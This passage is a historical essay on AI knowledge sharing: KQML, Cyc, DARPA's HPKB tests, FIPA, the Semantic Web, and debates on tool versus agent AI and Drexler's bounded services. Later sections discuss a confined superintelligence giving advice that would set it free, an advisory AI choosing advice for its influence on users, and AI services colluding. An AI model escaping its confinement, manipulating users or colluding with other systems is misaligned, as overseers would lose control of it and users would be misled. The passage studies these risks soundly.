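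For questions and answers, Tim Finin, Gio Wiederhold and others began work on the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). A KQML message wraps a statement in information about what the receiver should do with it. To get a fare, the trip planner from the earlier example could send the flight search this message:

```
(ask-one
   :sender      trip-planner
   :receiver    flight-search
   :reply-with  q7
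   :language    KIF
   :ontology    air-travel
   :content     (fare flight-212 ?price))
```

The innermost layer is the content, which asks for the value of `?price` that makes the statement about flight 212 true. The message layer surrounds it. The word `ask-one` marks the message as a question that needs one answer, where other words would mark a statement, a retraction or a standing request for updates. The same layer names the language and the ontology of the content. The outer layer, for communication, holds the sender, the receiver and a label, `q7`, which the flight search repeats in its reply so that the planner can match the two. Software can deliver the message without being able to interpret the content. (MCP and A2A, two protocols for today's language-model agents, also use structured messages but rely much more on descriptions in ordinary language.)

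A KQML message only names an ontology, so both programs must already use its terms in the same way. For example, they must agree on whether a "fare" includes taxes. The fourth group therefore set out to develop shared ontologies, and the rest of the plan depended on its success.

None of these remedies determined which program should act next. Neches and colleagues left that choice to the designers of each system. Users of KQML often relied on facilitators, programs that keep a list of the services other programs have advertised and pass each request to a suitable one. In the early 1990s, researchers around Stanford used this arrangement to connect four existing engineering programs. Each modelled a different aspect of one small robot arm, and changes in one model could be passed to the others. The developers had first agreed on the meaning of the terms the programs exchanged.

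### Cyc's single knowledge base

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down common sense by hand in one enormous knowledge base. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that everyone has. If he was right, connecting several of them would not help much, because none of them had the missing knowledge.

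In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1998 Cyc had slightly under a million axioms, or formal statements, about some 50,000 terms, and it was far from finished. Fewer than 2% of the axioms were simple facts of the kind found in an almanac. Most of the rest stated things people rarely write down, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, or that you have to be where a tool is to use it. Cyc drew conclusions with about three dozen special-purpose modules, one of which worked out the order of events by searching a graph.

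Neches and colleagues considered Cyc compatible with their plan, since it could be one very large entry in the library. The main difference was that their plan allowed separate communities to write small ontologies and connect them later, without adopting a common formal language. Cyc was more consistent because one organisation decided what every term meant, but anyone who wanted the full benefit had to accept those decisions.

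### A $34 million test

DARPA tested both approaches in its High-Performance Knowledge Bases project, which ran for three years until 1999 with a budget of $34 million and more than 15 contractors. The project aimed to let developers quickly build knowledge bases of around a million axioms, largely by reusing existing ones.

The project stands out because it measured its results. It counted correct answers and recorded how quickly people added knowledge, and the final version of its experiment plan ran to nearly 100 pages. *HPKB lessons learned*, a participant's message to people planning a later experiment, describes a complaint by Paul Cohen, one of the project's researchers, that much AI research offers only "existence proofs", which show that a program worked but not how well or how fast.

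In the main test, the systems acted as assistants to an intelligence analyst during a fictional crisis in which hostilities between Saudi Arabia and Iran lead to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A typical question was "What risks can Iran expect in sponsoring a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia?" The examiners generated such questions from templates with slots for countries, actions and periods. The developers had the templates in advance, but these allowed billions of questions, too many to prepare an answer to each one.

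Two teams built competing systems. One, led by the company Teknowledge, built its system around Cyc. The other, led by the contractor SAIC, connected theorem provers, text-search programs and several knowledge bases from different universities and companies through a common interface. The test therefore came close to comparing one large knowledge base with a network of smaller parts, although SAIC's team also used the most general terms from Cyc.

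In June 1998 each system went through seven rounds of about 110 questions, and experts graded more than 1,500 answers. On the first round of new questions, both systems got full marks for correctness on about 60% of the questions they answered. The developers then had four days to improve them, after which both systems reached about 70% on the same questions. On a new batch of similar questions the share fell back to about 60%, but the average score across all questions stayed near its improved level, so the new knowledge also helped with questions other than those that had prompted it.

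After the examiners changed the crisis scenario, Teknowledge's system, which used Cyc, led SAIC's by roughly ten percentage points. It also answered more questions throughout. The graders marked each answer separately for correctness, explanation, sources and the formal version of the question. If each answer is scored by its lowest mark, neither system did very well, but Teknowledge's got a good or perfect result about twice as often as SAIC's.

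This is weak evidence that one knowledge base is better than a network, because Cyc had a 13-year head start. Even with that head start, Teknowledge's team had to add about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to Cyc for the first year's test alone.

Reuse worked best in another of the project's tests, in which the systems had to predict how an enemy would repair or bypass a bombed bridge. Nobody had used Cyc for planning before, but its hierarchy already had one general kind of event that covered clearing rubble with a recovery vehicle, clearing mines with a plough and cutting into a river bank with a bulldozer. Its developers could therefore write a single rule for all three, that anyone who uses a device must have control of it. On the same task, a team from George Mason University nearly doubled its knowledge base in two weeks. The share of problems its system attempted rose from 48%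 to 80%, with almost no loss of correctness, and the graders rated its performance as expert.

### Five steps of reuse

A group at SRI International, a research institute on SAIC's team, recorded in detail what it took to use someone else's knowledge. The group started from Cyc's upper ontology, roughly 3,000 of Cyc's most general terms. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) divides the work into translation, comprehension, slicing, reformulation and merging.

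Translation converted Cyc's notation into one that SRI's software could read. For example, Cyc's `genls` became `subclass-of`. This was routine programming and took a small part of the total time. For comprehension, the engineers used a graphical browser and Cyc's documentation to learn what the ontology contained and how it was organised.

The engineers used slicing to select the part of the ontology they needed. They listed the terms they expected to use, and an algorithm added whatever those terms depended on. If the list included `performed-by`, which relates an action to an agent, the algorithm added "action" and "agent", then the classes above those, and so on until nothing new appeared. Any conclusion about the listed terms that follows from the full ontology also follows from this slice. In the first year the group used a simpler method that took only names and their descriptions,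 which left 446 of the 16,434 axioms. Its last slice had 2,544 axioms.

Reformulation changed how the ontology expressed some facts so that SRI's theorem prover could use them more efficiently. Cyc treats motherhood as a relation between two people, which by itself would allow John to have two mothers or none. The engineers turned it into a function, so that mother(John) has exactly one value. If Sue is John's mother, the prover can then replace mother(John) with Sue wherever it occurs. This can shorten a proof but can also give the prover more possibilities to search.

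Merging knowledge bases posed a different problem. After the first year, Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory combined its own knowledge base with SRI's and one from another Stanford group. The laboratory and SRI had used different ways to represent situations in which one party supports another. One way is to make support for a terrorist attack its own class, `supporting-terrorist-attack`, with each case as a member. Another is to give every action a field called `supports`, in which an engineer enters the attack. Both designs are sensible, and a person can see that they express the same thing, but a program that searched the `supports` field would find none of the cases recorded as members of the class.

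The two teams met and chose the `supports` field. They could also have kept both designs and written axioms to connect them, but somebody would first have had to notice that the designs were equivalent. Both teams wrote in KIF with a standard set of relation names, which made the merge easier but gave them no reason to prefer one design to the other.

Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000) do not consider agreeing about terms a technical problem, and they argue in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, SRI's final report on the project, that researchers had put too much emphasis on it. They expected merging to stop being a bottleneck once teams built on the same core from the start. That may well work within one project, but it is harder to see how it would work between organisations that have already built their systems, the ones the Knowledge Sharing Effort was mainly meant to connect.

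### How much did they reuse?

Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) proposed a measure of reuse in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* If a task needs n terms or axioms and k of them are in an earlier knowledge base, the reuse rate is k/n. In the project's first year, they found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others.

The SRI group applied the measure to its final knowledge base. Chaudhri and colleagues report that 16% of the names it needed for classes, relations and individual things were already in Cyc's upper ontology. The knowledge base from the end of the first year contained 21% of them, and the version from just before the final test contained 62%. Those figures are from their table, but their text gives about 35% for the first-year version and 80% for the pre-test version. Of the axioms the system used to answer questions,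 8% were in the upper ontology and 71% were in the pre-test version. The engineers therefore mostly reused their own recent work.

The 16% was still valuable, because nobody had designed Cyc for this task. The upper ontology contained every term the group needed to describe time, and every term for paths such as pipelines. One test question was "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?" The engineers turned it into a search for an attack that Iran performed, with a ballistic missile as the device, after the Shah's reign. "Attack", "performed by", "device used" and the comparison of times came from Cyc, so they had to add only ballistic missiles and the Shah's reign. (Their formal version does not mention wartime, so some of the meaning was lost even here.)

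Other groups had similar trouble with reuse. *Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability* (1999) describes a shared ontology for planning air campaigns. Its builders found it hard to make the ontology work well for both a single application and several. Chaudhri and colleagues add that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, even when the difference doesn't improve the system.

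More shared vocabulary would not have prevented some of the system's worst answers. SRI's engineers had written a rule that if a hostile act harms one of a country's interests, anything that helps the same interest is a viable response. US sanctions harm China's economic interests and a trade agreement would help them, so by this rule China could respond to the sanctions by offering the United States a trade deal. The political scientists who graded the answers rejected this. In Chaudhri and colleagues' summary of results by type of question, the system earned at least some credit for correctness on 34 of 40 test questions. But its answers to questions of this type averaged only half marks, even excluding those that got none.

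Writing such knowledge by hand was also expensive. In the early 2000s Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded through his company Vulcan, asked three teams to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. One team was Cycorp, which had taken over Cyc, and SRI led another. The best system's answers to new questions would have earned roughly a 3 out of 5 on the US Advanced Placement exam, but the encoding cost about $10,000 a page.

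### FIPA and Singh's objection

While DARPA's contractors worked on knowledge bases, companies tried to standardise the messages agents exchanged. By 1996 projects had adapted KQML in different ways, and their agents often could not communicate. That year a group of mainly telecommunications and electronics firms founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Its agent communication language resembled KQML but gave each type of message a formal definition.

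FIPA's definitions use a logic of belief. Agent i may inform agent j that p is true only if i believes p and does not believe that j already has a view on p. The message is meant to make j believe p. FIPA defined requests, refusals, proposals and other messages in a similar way, based on what the sender believes and intends.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected to this approach in his 1998 article *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*. An observer can see what an agent sends but not what it believes. Suppose a flight search program tells a trip planner that a seat is available, and the seat turns out to be taken. The flight search program followed the standard if it "believed" the seat was free and broke it otherwise. Its messages are the same in both cases, so no outsider can test whether it complies. Many programs also have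 nothing that clearly counts as a belief, so even their developers may be unable to tell whether they comply.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A flight search that offers a seat for €140 is then committed to that price, and anyone with a log of the messages can check whether it kept the commitment. Definitions based on belief can still guide a programmer who controls both agents. But FIPA's standard was meant to let agents from different companies work together, and those companies have reasons to distrust each other and can't see each other's code. Even with commitments, the two sides must agree on what counts as a seat, and somebody must enforce the price.

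Researchers used FIPA's language widely, especially through JADE, a free software platform, and FIPA joined the standards body IEEE in 2005. But the language never became the usual way to connect programs over the internet. Most developers used simple web requests instead. For each service, a programmer had to read the provider's documentation, work out what its terms meant and write new code.

### The Semantic Web

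In May 2001, World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila described a much larger version of the plan in their *Scientific American* article *The Semantic Web*. In their example, Lucy and her brother Pete have to arrange physical therapy for their mother. Lucy's software agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics near her mother's home that the insurance covers, and matches appointments to Lucy's and Pete's diaries. Pete dislikes the result because he would have to drive back in rush hour, so his agent searches again with stricter conditions.

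The agents in this story depend on web pages containing machine-readable statements, written as triples such as (Lisbon, capital of, Portugal). Each term points to an ontology that defines it. Berners-Lee and his co-authors expected publishers to use different ontologies and hoped they would add statements linking equivalent terms. They predicted that agents would become exponentially more effective as more of this data and more services appeared. This prediction comes closer to the generality claim than anything in the Knowledge Sharing Effort's plan, because nobody would have to plan each combination of services in advance.

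The standards were completed, including the triple format RDF and the ontology language OWL, but few of the agents were built. In 2006 Berners-Lee, Nigel Shadbolt and Wendy Hall acknowledged that the idea remained largely unrealised. One reason was that a publisher, such as a clinic, would have to pay immediately to describe its appointments in formal terms but would benefit only once there were agents to use the descriptions. Developers had little reason to write those agents while few clinics published the data.

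Schema.org succeeded partly because it removed this obstacle. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011 as a common vocabulary for describing things such as recipes, events and products on web pages. A site that used it could get a more detailed and attractive entry in search results, so its owner benefited at once. The vocabulary was small, with about 300 classes at first, and site owners did not have to write rules. By the mid-2010s, nearly a third of pages in a large sample from Google used it. Ramanathan Guha, an early leader of Cyc, was a founder of schema.org.

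The other main survivor was the knowledge graph, a large network of facts about people, places and things. Google introduced one in 2012 with about 500 million entries and 3.5 billion facts, and used it to answer simple questions directly on its results page. Unlike Cyc, which was mostly general rules with very few almanac facts, knowledge graphs contain billions of such facts and few rules. Facts are much easier than rules to collect automatically, and people disagree less about how to express them.

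Thomas Gruber, a co-author of the 1991 manifesto *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing*, notes on his page for the paper that its layers survived "somewhat scathed" in the Semantic Web's formalisms. But in the most successful uses of these formats, websites supply data to a search engine rather than querying each other as Lucy's agent queried the doctor's. The company that runs the search engine decides how to interpret and use the data.

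### Why the plan fell short

These projects provide good evidence for the composition claim. SRI's theorem prover could reason but did not hold the CIA's *World Fact Book*, which was on a server that could only look things up. Together, the two could answer questions that required both, but engineers had planned the connection between them.

The crisis-management test is also the best test of generality from this period, since outside experts set and graded questions that the developers had not seen. The systems passed only in a limited sense, because all the questions came from known templates about one subject and people added knowledge between rounds. Cyc's rule about devices is more impressive, because the hierarchy that let it apply so widely existed before the task, but a person still had to see that the rule was needed and write it. Nobody tested the agency claim. The knowledge bases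 only answered questions, and the agents in the *Scientific American* story were supposed to pursue Lucy's and Pete's goals rather than their own.

Reuse could work within limits, as Cyc's terms for time showed. Sharing stayed rare largely because agreeing on meaning took effort. SRI and Stanford needed a meeting about one concept even though they were on the same team and used the same format. Competing companies would have had many more differences over meaning and less reason to resolve them.

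But Cyc shows that agreement on terms would not have been enough. Lenat's team could settle the meaning of every term within one organisation, and they continued for decades. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. It found commercial uses, but it did not become generally intelligent, and it never began to learn mostly by reading, which Lenat had hoped it would.

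That points to weak reasoning. SRI's theorem prover drew the correct conclusion from the rule about responses to hostile acts, but nothing in the prover or the knowledge base could recognise that the conclusion was silly. *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse* repeats a common distinction between reusing ontologies ("knowing what") and reusing problem-solving methods ("knowing how"). The sharing projects made most of their progress on reusing ontologies. As with blackboard systems, people still had to decide which knowledge to apply to a new problem and when to ignore it.

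## The dispute over services and agents, 1986 to 2023

While engineers struggled to make two knowledge bases define one concept the same way, other people argued about whether connected programs might one day think and, if so, whether they would have goals. The people in this debate ran few experiments, but later writers on networks of AI agents still argue from their positions.

### Mindless parts

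Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the strongest claims. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he tried to explain how intelligence could come from parts that have none. He called these parts agents, but they are much simpler than today's AI agents. *Examining the Society of Mind*, a later account of the theory, describes each as about the size of a simple subroutine, a short piece of a computer program.

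His main example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder calls on another called Add, which calls on others, including Find to locate a free block and Get to pick it up. Someone watching Builder from outside would think it knew how to make towers. Inside, there would be only switches turning each other on and off, and the skill would come from how they are arranged.

Minsky made it a strict rule to replace any agent that had to do something complicated with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise, he thought, his theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. The rule is also useful for judging AI systems. A network that owes its breadth to a language model depends on that model as the chess machine depended on the hidden person.

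Brains are good evidence for Minsky's claim in at least one case, since a neuron cannot think. But he claimed only that mindless parts become intelligent when joined "in certain very special ways", and most of the difficulty lies in finding those ways. Even Find has to avoid the block that is holding up the tower, so it must interpret the scene in light of Builder's goal. Minsky admitted that this would require a theory of understanding and a theory of how a machine could have a goal.

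Evolution and childhood learning shape the connections in a brain. But nobody selects the connections between a calendar and a flight search to produce intelligence, so the example of the brain gives little reason to expect intelligence from connecting ordinary software.

### Networks that wake up

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested that intelligence might arise without anyone designing it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.

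The words in brackets weaken the claim considerably, since the users are already intelligent. Vinge treated networks as a form of intelligence amplification, in which computers extend what people can do. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. This is a plausible claim about what people and machines can do together, but it doesn't show that the pair has a mind or a goal that the person lacks.

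Vinge did not explain how the waking up would happen. He based his dates mainly on steady hardware improvement, and he accepted that the whole forecast could fail. He wrote that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, progress would level off and nothing would wake up.

By 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was being asked about a version of this idea in half of his interviews. The idea was that the internet would become intelligent once it was big and complex enough. He grouped it with other proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence, such as entering common-sense facts until a mind appears. He objected that ignorance of how something works is a fact about the observer, so it cannot be the reason the thing works. Calling a network "complex enough" gives no reason to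 expect it to produce thought rather than some other effect, such as traffic jams.

This is a good objection to Vinge's suggestion as an explanation, but a poor guide to what engineers can build. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about enthusiasm for neural networks, and developers have since trained them into broad language models without knowing in detail how the results work. However, training repeatedly adjusts billions of connections to reduce a measured error. Nothing comparable happens to the internet as a whole, so the success of neural networks is weak evidence that the internet will wake up.

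### Would AI projects share what they know?

Yudkowsky gave this answer during a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. The two men disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. The answer depended largely on whether AI projects would trade modules and knowledge. If projects traded, ability would grow across an economy of systems, none of which had to be general. Otherwise, each project would have to make everything itself, and one might pull far ahead.

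Yudkowsky described the networked future he thought Hanson expected, but warned that he might have it wrong. In this future, many AIs would each have humanlike common sense in one field. Together they might be more competent than any person, though no single AI would be. They would trade knowledge and skills and improve collectively. This is close to the patchwork hypothesis, which other researchers revived in 2025.

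He doubted that such specialists could exist. In his view, each human ability is produced by many specialised parts of the brain that pass information to each other. A program might beat people at chess without playing the way they do, as IBM's Deep Blue did. But a program that could do biology research as a person does would need most of a mind, and that mind could learn other jobs too. He compared a humanlike specialist to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

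He also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs with identical code each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", and they need another language designed for sharing them. The barrier is much higher between AIs with different designs. In 2008, developers could not buy ready-made concepts and plug them into a new program. They bought or collected examples and had each program learn from scratch, and cheaper computing would make that even more attractive. Yudkowsky expected improvements to an AI's code to stay local for the same reason.

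In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that this was typical of a young technology. New inventions usually appear in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, before people settle on a few designs that work. Standards then make it easier to share improvements. Academic researchers cared little about compatibility because they wanted to write papers, whereas companies that sold software tried much harder to match standards. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from just raw data and the right mathematical design. An AI would also need a great deal of content, and groups that shared content would usually beat loners who started from scratch.

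### Two readings of Cyc

Both men knew that sharing had gone badly so far, and Cyc was their main example. Hanson defended Cyc in "I Heart Cyc". Douglas Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. He concluded from it that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and this led him to build Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible. He blamed the lack of sharing on researchers who were too comfortable starting every project from scratch, and he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if Lenat was right about its importance.

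Yudkowsky thought there was almost nothing to import. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Cyc would keep some simple mathematics, but its statements about Paris and France would turn out to be strings related to other strings. Hanson answered that a person whose every word was replaced at random couldn't hold a conversation either.

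Hanson's answer is fair about conversation, but a person with scrambled words could still find the kitchen, while Cyc had no such contact with the world. On this reading, even perfect agreement about terms would have given the Knowledge Sharing Effort only a large stock of sentences that people understood and programs mostly did not. This is a little too harsh, because SRI did get useful answers about time and geography using Cyc's terms. But the same system also gave absurd advice about trade deals, which fits this reading.

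*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, scored these predictions by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years. It scored the Cyc prediction in Yudkowsky's favor without much hesitation, because leading AI systems did not need Cyc's knowledge. By 2011, Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

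The review favoured Hanson on sharing. AI designs had converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so an improvement to it helped with speech, images and text. Developers routinely reused the internal representations one network had learned for a different task, and they could connect a language model to a vision model without enormous difficulty. They could even average the numbers inside two image generators fine-tuned from the same original and get a sensible mixture.

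Several readers disputed this part of the verdict. Averaging generally works only if the networks shared a starting point and early training, which rules out most pairs of large models. One reader argued that developers still mostly retrain systems without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Another doubted that a model could easily pass a fact it had learned to a separately trained model. Defenders of the verdict pointed out that hobbyists were already transferring skills from GPT-4 to smaller models by having GPT-4 write training examples.

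In that last method, the models exchange ordinary text. Yudkowsky had said that AIs would need a special language for sharing knowledge, but human language served the purpose once programs could use it. Hanson was also right that an AI would have to inherit a large part of what humanity already knew, though he expected people to enter much of it by hand, whereas language models absorbed it from text.

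But easy sharing does not settle where generality comes from. Developers most often share a whole broad model, which they then adapt to a narrow job. This fits Yudkowsky's toaster argument much better than it fits an economy of specialists. A system that can do one demanding job with humanlike common sense has generally been able to do many others.

### Tools, agents and the last step

A separate dispute concerned what very capable systems would do with their abilities. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disputed this in 1993, asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years, he thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that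 would also set him free. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

In a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a simpler safeguard: building AI as a tool rather than an agent. In his account, both calculate which action A would most increase some quantity P, given the available data. A tool then displays A, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries A out. Google Maps, for example, finds the fastest route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought developers could build very powerful AI this way, and that researchers who worried about dangerous agents had neglected the option.

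Yudkowsky replied that route planning is an unusually easy case. A driver wants to arrive soon, and a line on a map tells her nearly everything she needs to know about the plan. A plan to eradicate a disease might have thousands of consequences. To summarise the plan honestly, a program would have to judge which consequences people care about, and that judgement is much of what makes agents hard to build safely. A program that chooses advice by predicting its results may also have to predict how the user will react, so it could end up selecting advice for its influence on her.

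Karnofsky's distinction applies to single systems and is harder to maintain when programs are connected. A flight search that displays the cheapest fare is a tool. If a developer sends its output straight to a payment program, the two programs together buy tickets, although neither has changed. The last step, from advice to action, can therefore come from the connection between programs.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that developers would keep letting advisory software act without human approval. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm whose software acts by itself will tend to beat a firm whose software only advises. In high-speed trading, for instance, waiting for a person's approval would make the system useless.

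His other argument concerns ability rather than speed. Many parts of intelligence consist of choosing actions, such as which data to learn from, where to look next, how long to think about a problem, or which experiment to run. A system trained to make those choices well should outperform one that passively processes whatever it receives. If he is right, a tool that cannot act will often perform worse than one that can.

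The economic argument is strongest where errors do little harm or speed is essential, and weaker where a mistake could ruin the firm. The argument from ability has held up well, since language models become more useful when they can decide what to search for and when to run a program. But it supports less than the essay's title suggests. A system can choose its own searches to answer one question and then stop, which makes it an agent only for the length of the task, with a goal that someone else gave it.

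### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler returned to the subject with a much fuller proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that researchers had too often pictured advanced AI as one mind with goals, while the AI around them was a growing collection of services such as translation and image recognition. He called the end point of this growth Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that services can be bounded and that developing a new service is itself a service. In his view, a system that has both bounded services and the service of developing new ones has general intelligence, so nobody needs to build a unified agent. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* describes agency in his model as one optional capability among others.

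Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report in 2019, summed up a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has received a text and returned a translation. The system might know a great deal of history, psychology and geophysics, because all of these help with difficult passages. But if developers train it for quality and efficiency, any computation used for something else is waste. Drexler concluded that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead a system to plan or scheme.

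A service in this sense has a narrow task but may have very broad knowledge, so it avoids Yudkowsky's toaster argument, which is an objection to specialists with narrow minds. This breadth also separates the theory from the older hope that simple programs could add up to something general.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher who reviewed the report in 2019, doubted that all valuable work could be divided up this way. He contrasted translation, which has a natural end, with running a company, which involves plans that last for years and draw on many subjects at once. Drexler answered that large projects already have parts. Engineers who design an aircraft propose options, simulate them, compare costs and consult the client, and separate systems could do each of these tasks without any of them having the goal of getting the aircraft built. He also thought that human oversight would add value,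 because clients want to influence the design.

This works well for engineering, where people have long experience of dividing the labour. It is less convincing for new kinds of problems, where working out how to divide the task is often the hardest part.

### Development as a service

Drexler's next premise, meant to deal with new problems, is that if no existing service can do a job, another service develops one that can. He assumed that advances in AI will allow the automation of all human tasks, and argued that this includes the remaining work of AI research and development, since that work consists of human tasks. The development services would interpret a request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, then build, test, monitor and upgrade the result.

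In this picture, one stable system builds another, so no system has to rewrite itself. A finished translation system, for example, contains no components for developing AI. Developers can test it thoroughly before release, which would be much harder with an agent that kept changing its own code. They can also pool data from many copies, as makers of self-driving cars do when they train on millions of miles of driving from a fleet.

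The three-line argument is valid, but its first line already contains most of the conclusion. It shows that AI will do AI research if it can do everything, but not whether specialised services or one broad system will reach that point. Drexler's examples from 2017 were programs that searched for better network designs and training methods. He acknowledged that people still had to define what the programs searched through, and would for some time, a limit much like the one blackboard systems had reached.

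Looking back in 2023, Drexler found that the most striking uses of AI to develop AI were language models that generated training data for other language models. He also cited the use of AI feedback to help train models. These examples support his claim that AI can improve without any system modifying itself. But the models used were broad, so the examples are poor evidence that specialised services can develop AI.

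### From services to general ability

Drexler concluded from the first two premises that general ability would follow. He equated general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities, so a set of services that could always produce the next service would be generally intelligent by definition. He also sketched how such a set might find the right service for a job, under the heading of tiling the space of tasks.

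The idea is to represent each task and each service as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar tasks lie close together. The system sends a new task with vector t to the service whose vector sᵢ gives the smallest distance ‖t − sᵢ‖. If even the nearest service is too far away, the task goes to the services that develop new ones. As new services fill the gaps, they cover more of the space.

Separate services can cover many tasks without being able to combine their results. For example, neither the calendar nor the flight search can by itself answer the earlier question of whether moving Friday's meeting would be cheaper than flying on Saturday. Drexler recognised that broad ability requires some way to combine services, and he expected some services to specialise in coordinating others. But a coordinator that can combine services for any new question needs much of the generality that the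 theory is supposed to explain.

Shah also objected that developers have often got better results by training one system on a whole task than by dividing the task between modules and designing the connections. HARPY's victory over Hearsay-II was an early example of something similar. Drexler's report gives two answers. The first is that training on a whole task is powerful but still bounded by that task, so it can produce good components for a larger system. The second is that networks trained on apparently indivisible tasks often learn to divide the labour internally, which suggests that specialisation is useful whether it is designed or learned.

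The second answer hurts the case for separate services more than it helps, because if one network can develop its own specialists during training, nobody has to assemble services to get the benefits of specialisation. Hanson, who also reviewed the report, asked how "lumpy" AI progress would be, that is, whether it would come in many small advances or a few large ones. Small advances would favour a market of many services. A single large advance could make one broad system better than most of those services at once, and language models came fairly close to that.

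Drexler accepted much of this in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology could instead translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a unified general system would be more complex than a collection of services. He wrote that language models undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He still expected practical systems to combine several models, and pointed out that developers still adapt broad models to focused jobs through training and instructions. He summarised this as "Generality facilitates specialization", which nearly reverses the order of his original argument.

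### The optional agent

The last premise is that a unified agent would add little value once comprehensive services existed. Part of Drexler's case is mathematical. Theorists often describe an ideal agent as one that maximises a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Drexler pointed out that a system of such agents need not maximise any utility function itself.

Voting gives a simple example. Suppose three programs rank the ways to handle Friday, and the system follows the majority:

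| Program | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | train | flight | stay home |
| Flight search | flight | stay home | train |
| Payment program | stay home | train | flight |

Two of the three programs rank the train above the flight, two rank the flight above staying home, and two rank staying home above the train. Each program's own ranking is consistent, but the system's combined ranking is circular. A utility function for the whole system would need u(train) > u(flight) > u(stay home) > u(train), which is impossible.

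So a collection of capable agents will not automatically behave as a single agent. But this gives limited reassurance, because consistency is a demanding standard. People sometimes have circular preferences and still pursue goals. When philosophers explain what makes a group one agent, they also consider features other than a single utility function.

Drexler also argued on practical grounds that services can supply what buyers want, such as translations, designs and advice. Services can also compete and check each other's work. He thought it would be fairly easy to prevent capable systems from colluding if they differed in knowledge and role and had no memory of past dealings. Gwern's argument about competition challenges this case, since a firm might gain by letting AI decide as well as advise. Drexler replied that competition gives little incentive to hand over strategic decisions in particular,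 because these usually allow leaders time to take excellent advice from AI and still make the choice themselves.

That reply is reasonable for a government deciding on a treaty, but many consequential decisions are different. A company may leave thousands of small pricing or purchasing decisions to software and find that together they amount to a strategy. Drexler did not claim that agents would be useless or hard to build. He warned in his report that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to develop. By 2023 he thought that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

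### General now, and general later

Readers of this debate often confuse the claim that a network of AI systems can be general without being an agent with the prediction that such a network will not become one. A single clear example would establish the claim but not the prediction, which depends on what developers, customers and competitors do over many years.

Drexler made a good case that a system can be general without being an agent, since answering any question or developing any service on request does not require a lasting goal of its own. Language models strengthened this case in an unexpected way. They are broad models rather than networks of narrow services, but they can still do a single task and stop.

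His case for the second was always more qualified. He presented the services model partly as a description of current AI and partly as advice about how to build it, which developers could ignore. Gwern's pressures would act on each component and on the way people connect it to others. A network could also change without anyone deciding to build an agent. Drexler expected that systems of services would tend to acquire resources and persist, because services that do so spread at the expense of those that don't. He compared these tendencies to tropisms, like a plant bending towards light, and denied that they amount to a will. The three travel programs that push people to take more trips would be a small example.

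It is uncertain whether a tropism ever becomes a goal, and the report listed the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" among the subjects for further study. In 2023 Drexler added that selection pressures of this kind work on an evolutionary timescale, but that AI can evolve quickly.

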